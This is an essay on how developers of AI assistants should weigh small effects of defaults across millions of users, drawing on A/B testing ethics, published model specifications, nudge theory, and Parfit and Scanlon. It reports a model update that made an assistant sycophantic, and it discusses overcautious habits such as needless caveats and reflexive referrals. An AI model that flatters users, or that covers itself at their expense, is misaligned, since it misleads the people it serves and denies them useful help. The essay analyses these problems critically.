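DeliberationBench is therefore more useful for judging a shift than for finding one. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, since an assistant might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll would. The method also needs a recent deliberative poll on the same question, and none exists for most of what people ask assistants, such as whether they should take a particular job.

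### Consent

Large experiments on users have been controversial since at least 2014, when researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published a study of "emotional contagion". In a week-long experiment on 689,003 users in 2012, Facebook showed some people fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves. The largest effect was about d = 0.02, but the researchers argued that even much smaller effects would matter at Facebook's scale.

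Critics objected that Facebook had tried to alter people's moods without asking them or letting them opt out. The company had relied on the general data policy that users accept when they join. The journal later published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully met the principles of informed consent.

The main reply is that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew how its usual choice affected them. An untested default is also an intervention, and it reaches everyone. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls it the "A/B illusion" when people object to a comparison of two policies but would accept either one if a company imposed it without a comparison. OpenAI, for example, tested the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, then gave it to everyone without proactively announcing the change in behaviour.

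This reply works best when the developer doesn't know which version is better and could reasonably have given either to everyone, as with two wordings of a referral to a doctor. Removing the crisis line from replies to suicidal users to see how many fewer of them call would not meet this condition, because the developer has good reason to expect harm.

The reply also doesn't justify secrecy. A developer can tell users that it runs such tests, let them opt out and publish what it finds. Asking for explicit consent to each test is harder, because people may react differently to flattery if they know it is being tested. OpenAI's plan to try some models on volunteers avoids most of the objections, but volunteers may be more experienced than other users and quicker to notice flattery. Following up on private decisions, such as whether someone left a partner or saw a doctor, would give the developer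 much better evidence than counting return visits, but it also needs clearer permission.

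## How should specification writers weigh aggregate effects?

Even a perfect A/B test would only measure how many decisions a default changes. Specification writers would still have to judge whether the change is worth making. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published relevant guidance, though neither wrote it mainly to address small effects.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic is more explicit about scale. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to help people reason and weigh evidence well, and to avoid encouraging excessive dependence on AI or a "homogenization of views".

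They also ask Claude to treat each reply as a policy by imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and looking for the best way to respond to all of them. In their example, the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few of the 1,000 might mean harm, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million is dangerous, but help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm or because the other senders would benefit a great deal.

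The exercise is fairly realistic because all copies of a model share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), so they give much the same reply to the same message.

A specification writer could use the exercise for defaults too, by imagining 1,000 people who ask about a headache and working out what a referral would do for each of them. But Askell and colleagues use it mainly to decide whether to help with risky requests, and a writer can't use it to work out how many people's wasted seconds equal one missed emergency. They list factors that affect a harm's weight, including how probable, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but they leave the weighing to judgement.

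White lies come closest to having a fixed answer. Telling someone that you love a disappointing gift may be kind, but Claude has so many conversations that such lies could damage everyone's trust in it. Claude should therefore not tell even white lies, because the harm spread over all users outweighs the small benefit to one of them.

Askell and colleagues also count excessive caution as a drawback. They don't want Claude to add needless caveats, lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, or check in more often than a simple task requires. They describe another drawback that adding up reading time would miss. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to, and this could affect its behaviour in unrelated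 conversations.

Claude can't see the combined effect of its habits from inside one conversation, but Anthropic can see patterns across many. Askell and colleagues give this as one reason for Anthropic to issue more specific guidelines. This suggests that the model should adapt to the person while specification writers take responsibility for the aggregate effects.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

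The new version of OpenAI's specification drops most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default, and the model should not assume a user wants one side of an argument just because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI is trying to let style vary without changing the content. This may be difficult, since training models to sound warmer has also made them less accurate.

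Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the likely meanings if it can and ask for clarification if it needs to. It should also check with users who might regret their request. For example, it can help someone who wants to send an angry email reconsider, but it must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

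OpenAI mentions scale in its "red lines", the commitments it applies to every use of its models. In the October 2025 version, it promised not to allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines have not changed. They cover deliberate abuse, not a closing question that wastes three seconds of a billion people's time. OpenAI's commitment not to treat time spent as a goal rules out one motive for adding such a question, but doesn't provide a way to weigh its effect.

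Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach anyone what to do in hard cases. Aggregate effects are a similar case, because both companies' documents contain relevant values but no method for weighing a small burden on everyone against a large benefit to a few.

Writing a default down also doesn't ensure that the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully reflect the new version of the Spec either.

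### Is any default neutral?

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argued that people who decide how options are presented can't avoid influencing what others choose. In their example, a cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and the order affects what people take, so the manager may as well choose an order that is good for the customers, provided they can easily pick something else. Much of what an assistant does is like this. Every reply must have some length and tone, and if the developer doesn't choose them, they will be whatever training happens to produce.

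The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that unavoidable influence doesn't justify deliberate steering. They argued that someone who designs a choice to exploit flaws in people's reasoning takes some control over how those people decide, even if every option stays open and the result is good. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a related objection about dignity in *It's All for Your Own Good* (2014). He would rather become a better chooser than have someone take advantage of his thoughtlessness to benefit him.

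These objections apply to some assistant defaults much more than to others. An assistant that explains why a doctor should look at a mole gives the user a reason, which the user can reject. If a developer has the assistant end its answers with offers of more help because people tend to say yes to questions, the offers will get replies whether or not they are useful.

The cafeteria argument is also weaker when the developer can leave something out. A cafeteria has to put its food in some order, but a reply can end without an offer. Leaving out the offer still has effects, because some users will miss out on a draft they would have liked, but it doesn't direct them towards a next step the developer chose.

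Sunstein and Thaler are right that a developer can't escape responsibility by calling its current default neutral, but as their critics point out, this doesn't settle which effects the developer may aim for.

### Total welfare, informed choice or asking

One approach is to choose the default with the highest total expected welfare. The developer multiplies the chance of each effect by how much it matters to the person affected, then adds up the results for everyone. The best argument for this is that a missed appointment is just as bad for a patient however many other people use the product, so the harm counts even if the average effect across users is tiny.

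The main practical difficulty is putting time, health, money and understanding on one scale. The developer also has to decide what counts as a benefit, which gives a private company a lot of power over people who never agreed to its weights. A defender of weighing aggregate effects can answer that every default implies some weights. A company that adds a caveat to each reply has already judged that the protection is worth the reading time, and others can criticise that judgement only if the company writes it down.

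Another approach is to base the weights on what users would choose if they were well informed. Sunstein and Thaler had a similar idea in mind when they expressed concern about choices people would change if they had complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and no lack of willpower. Askell and colleagues apply a similar test to dependence on Claude, which they consider acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

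This avoids some of the paternalism, but it requires the developer to know what people would want under conditions that never occur. The economist Robert Sugden and others doubt that people have a consistent set of preferences behind their inconsistent choices. If they don't, a developer could easily mistake its own wishes for theirs. As a partial safeguard, the developer could show a sample of users both versions of a default, explain the known effects of each, and ask which they would want as the standard. The developer would at least learn whether users objected once they knew the effects.

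Users will also disagree. If 60% want closing offers and 40% don't, either default is wrong for many people. The obvious solution is to ask each person, or to infer their preference from how they use the assistant. A ten-second question that spares someone an unwanted three-second offer in each reply saves them time overall after four replies.

An assistant has dozens of defaults, and few people would answer a question about each. Many users never change their settings, so the developer still needs to choose defaults for them. Inferring preferences takes no effort from users, but an assistant that learns someone enjoys praise may give them more of it, and they may not notice that it has also stopped raising objections.

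Personalisation therefore suits length, format and closing offers better than it does accuracy or warnings. Askell and colleagues draw a similar line for referrals. Users who just want to vent can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as they show no signs of being at risk.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, where they are easy to change, to give users more freedom and avoid being paternalistic. A default that people can easily reverse also does less harm when it is wrong, but they have to notice it first, and people rarely notice what an assistant has left out.

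### Many small costs against one grave harm

The approaches so far mostly assume that a total is worth minimising or maximising. Philosophers disagree about whether trivial harms to many people can together outweigh a grave harm to one.

Derek Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a well-known warning against ignoring small effects. In the first version, 1,000 torturers each have one victim and press a button 1,000 times. Each press increases the victim's pain too slightly to notice, but by the end the victims are in agony. In the second version, each torturer presses a button once, which slightly increases the pain of all 1,000 victims. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no individual torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

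Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly. An act can be wrong because of effects that nobody can perceive, or because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm. A developer has even less of an excuse than a single torturer, because it wrote the instruction behind the whole set of replies. It can't defend a default by pointing out that each reply does very little.

The comparison is limited, though, because the small increases in Parfit's example build up in each victim until the pain is severe. If a default takes three seconds from each of a billion people, nobody suffers anything comparable. The example is a better guide to cases where one person meets the same default thousands of times, or meets hundreds of small defaults that all affect them in the same direction.

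T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives the opposite warning. In its example, equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on the arm of a technician, Jones, and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many viewers are watching.

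Scanlon's reason is that a principle has to be justifiable to each person separately. Jones can object to an hour of electric shocks, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match, and no viewer's objection grows stronger because millions of others share it. Scanlon does let numbers count when the harms are similar, so a rescuer should save more lives rather than fewer. He also suggests that a somewhat lesser harm, such as losing one's sight, may be serious enough for the number of people who suffer it to count against a death.

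Suppose a developer is considering adding a three-second warning to every answer about common painkillers, telling people not to combine them with blood thinners. Reading a billion of these warnings would take about 833,000 hours. Suppose also that they would prevent one fatal bleed, and that the person saved would live another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. If an hour of reading counted as much as an hour of life, the developer should leave the warning out.

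Someone who adds up welfare doesn't have to value the hours equally, since losing three seconds hardly makes anyone's life worse. But if those seconds have any value, the time lost by enough readers will outweigh the death. On Scanlon's view, no number of readers can outweigh it, because the person who might bleed to death has a much stronger complaint than anyone who has to read one more sentence.

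That seems right about the warning, but the same reasoning would lead to unacceptable conclusions if it applied to every risk. The philosopher Alastair Norcross points out that we accept speed limits high enough to cause extra deaths, largely for convenience. A common reply is to compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. Each driver gets a faster journey every day in return for a very small risk, and most might think that fair.

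This reply is less convincing in the blood thinner case. Removing the warning would save everyone three seconds, but only people who take blood thinners would bear the risk, and they couldn't reasonably consider that a fair exchange. Specification writers should therefore ask whether the people who benefit from a default are also the people it might harm.

Parfit's example becomes relevant again once there are many warnings. Suppose the developer accepts ten such sentences, each of which could save a life, and someone reads all ten in each of 20 replies a day. That person would spend about 61 hours a year reading them. Each sentence seems to take almost no time, but one person could reasonably complain about the total.

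The two arguments are compatible. Scanlon's gives the developer good reason to warn people who might be in danger, and Parfit's gives it good reason to judge all its warnings together. The developer could do both by showing this warning the first time someone asks about painkillers, and again if they mention a blood thinner.

### Should assistants suggest plant-based meals?

Most people would agree that a fatal bleed is bad, but people disagree much more about eating meat. A useful test is therefore the proposal that an assistant suggest a plant-based meal when someone asks what to cook and mentions no dietary preference. Anyone who wanted meat could ask for it.

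The case in favour starts with Sunstein and Thaler's point, which implies that an assistant that suggests roast chicken has also made a choice. It probably did so because meat recipes are common in its training data. A plant-based suggestion would spare some animals and lower emissions, and a user who dislikes it loses a few seconds. Askell and colleagues include animal welfare among the many values they want Claude to weigh.

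If assistants suggested meatless dinners by default, the effect would probably be modest. Changing the default has worked better than other nudges for reducing meat eating, but one sceptic estimates that defaults reduce meat consumption by only one to two percentage points when organisations scale them up. If that held for assistants, 100 million dinner suggestions would lead to one to two million fewer dinners with meat. It may well not hold, because someone who gets a recipe still has to shop for and cook it, and might eat more meat the next day.

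Adding up welfare supports the proposal if animals' suffering counts for much, because one or two million dinners is a lot and the inconvenience to each user is tiny. Scanlon's approach could support it too. If animals can have complaints, which is disputed, a hen that spends its life in a cage has a stronger one than a person who has to ask twice for a chicken recipe. So specification writers can't dismiss the proposal just because its average effect is small.

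What informed users would choose is less clear, because the main beneficiaries aren't users. Some people would welcome the suggestion. Others would object if they learned that the assistant had left out meat to change what they eat, especially if they had asked only for something quick. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt a rule from the philosopher John Rawls that excludes any policy its makers would not be willing to defend publicly. The developer could meet this condition by announcing the default and its purpose, but many users would never see the announcement.

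The strongest objection is that a company shouldn't use its position to steer people on questions where they reasonably disagree about values. This objection grows stronger with the number of users, since a popular assistant might give the same suggestion to everyone who asks. Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself by default, and they treat selective emphasis that creates a false impression as a form of deception. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, which by definition include its defaults.

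Specification writers can also imagine the policy reversed. If a developer with friends in the beef industry made steak the standard suggestion, supporters of plant-based defaults would probably not accept the defence that users could ask for lentils. They might answer that the cases differ because factory farming is wrong and eating lentils isn't. That may be true, but each side would make a similar argument, and the developer would still be settling the dispute for everyone.

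One problem with avoiding contested values is that it can protect whatever is already common. If an assistant suggests meals in proportion to existing recipes, most of its suggestions will contain meat, and calling this neutral would repeat the mistake about the cafeteria. A developer also can't avoid every disagreement. Some people object to vaccines, but that is a poor reason for an assistant to hide the evidence about them.

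Here, asking users about their diet works better than any fixed default. Diet is easy to state, stays fairly stable and matters to many users for religious or medical reasons as well as ethical ones. The assistant could ask once and remember the answer. Until then, it could offer a short list with at least one plant-based dish and explain the environmental or welfare differences to anyone who wants to know. A vegetarian recipe app or a university canteen could still switch on the plant-based default, because its customers can see what kind of service they have chosen.

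This gives up part of the possible reduction in meat eating. Someone who is certain that animals' interests should prevail will find that loss too great, and no method of adding up effects will settle the disagreement. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Model Spec. For a default like this one, such a consultation is more useful than a more precise estimate.

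### A worked decision on closing offers after health answers

The procedure below combines the evidence and arguments about defaults, but it is not an established method. Nobody has tested whether developers who use it choose better defaults. Its numbers are invented, except those from research on nudges.

Suppose a developer's assistant ends its answers to health questions with "Would you like a plan for managing this at home?" The developer wants to know whether to keep this offer.

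The developer should first name the outcome it cares about. Return visits and thumbs-up ratings are easy to count, but neither shows whether people get the care they need. A better measure is the share of people with urgent symptoms who seek care in time. The developer should also count unnecessary medical visits and users' time, so that it doesn't improve one outcome by ignoring the others.

Next it needs a range for the likely effect. Suppose 2,000 people imagine having an urgent problem and read the same advice to see a doctor that day. Some of them also see the home-plan offer. Of that group, 66% say they would go, compared with 70% of the rest. The four-point difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points.

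The developer should shrink that estimate because the study is small. No one has measured how closing offers affect decisions like this, so zero is a reasonable starting average. A standard deviation of one point is a cautious guess, given that the average message from a nudge unit shifts behaviour by 1.4 points. With these assumptions, the estimate becomes a fall of about 0.75 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of one. If the developer starts with a standard deviation of two points instead, the estimated fall is 1.9 points. The developer should record both estimates, because the choice of standard deviation is partly a guess.

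Suppose the assistant answers ten million health questions a week and 2% of them, or 200,000, describe something urgent. If the share of people with urgent questions who seek care in time falls by 0.75 percentage points, 1,500 fewer of them do so each week. The range is from 5,000 fewer to 2,000 more.

The offer also has benefits. It takes three seconds to read, but if a fifth of the ten million users accept it and each saves 20 seconds of typing, the net saving is ten million seconds a week, or an average of one second per user.

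The developer now has to check who would be harmed. Nearly all the people who save time have minor problems, while the harm falls on people with urgent ones, who may not realise that they are ill. This closely resembles Scanlon's case. Saving ten million people one second each doesn't justify making some of them miss urgent care. Someone who adds up welfare would probably agree, since the total saving of about 2,800 hours is small compared with the harm from 1,500 delays. When the approaches agree like this, the developer doesn't need to settle which one is right.

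It should also look for people for whom the effect differs from the average. Those who describe their symptoms badly may receive a mild answer to a serious problem, and offering a home plan would then reinforce the mistake. People with severe health anxiety may accept every offer and keep asking for reassurance. For people who live far from a clinic or can't afford one, a home plan may be the most useful thing the assistant can provide.

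Removing the offer is only one of the alternatives.

| Closing line | Who might benefit | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| None | People who already have what they need | Some miss help they would have wanted |
| Offer of a plan for managing at home | People with a cold or a strained muscle | Suggests that staying at home is safe |
| Offer to find a clinic that is open | People who need care soon | More unnecessary visits if the referral was wrong |
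| Offer to talk more about the symptoms | People who left out something important | Delays care if the problem is already clearly urgent |

What the assistant should offer at the end of a response, if anything, depends on the answer it has just given. When it recommends urgent care, it should not offer a home plan, because the offer weakens the advice. It could offer to find a clinic, or stop there. In an emergency, it should tell the person to call an ambulance and add nothing that invites them to keep typing. When the problem seems minor, a home plan is reasonable, but the assistant should first ask about any symptom that would change its advice. Once it has given a complete answer, it doesn't need to offer anything.

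The developer can adopt this rule before it has firm evidence, because the rule takes very little away from users and is easy to reverse. The developer would be wise to start with an instruction in the system prompt, because training the model never to offer help after health questions might make it less helpful elsewhere, for the reason Askell and colleagues give about referrals.

A test can then settle the remaining uncertainty. The developer already has reason to expect harm from the home-plan offer, so it shouldn't randomly assign that offer to people with urgent symptoms. It can fairly compare an offer to find a clinic with no offer. Detecting a one-percentage-point change from 70% would take about 33,600 urgent cases in each group. If only 5% of people answer a follow-up survey, the developer needs to invite about 1.3 million people, which would take roughly seven weeks at 200,000 urgent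 cases a week.

Before the test starts, the developer should write down which results would lead it to keep or remove the clinic offer. For example, it might keep the offer if follow-through rises by at least one point and unnecessary visits rise by no more than an agreed amount, and remove it otherwise. If the result is too imprecise to tell, the developer should keep the version that is less likely to harm people with urgent symptoms and report publicly that the test was inconclusive.

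Finally, the developer should set a date for review, perhaps in six months or at the next major model release, whichever comes first, and name the person responsible. A new model might recognise urgent symptoms reliably enough to make home plans safer, or its warmer tone might make those plans more persuasive. Without a review, the offer may stay in place through inertia, much as employees stay at a preset savings rate.
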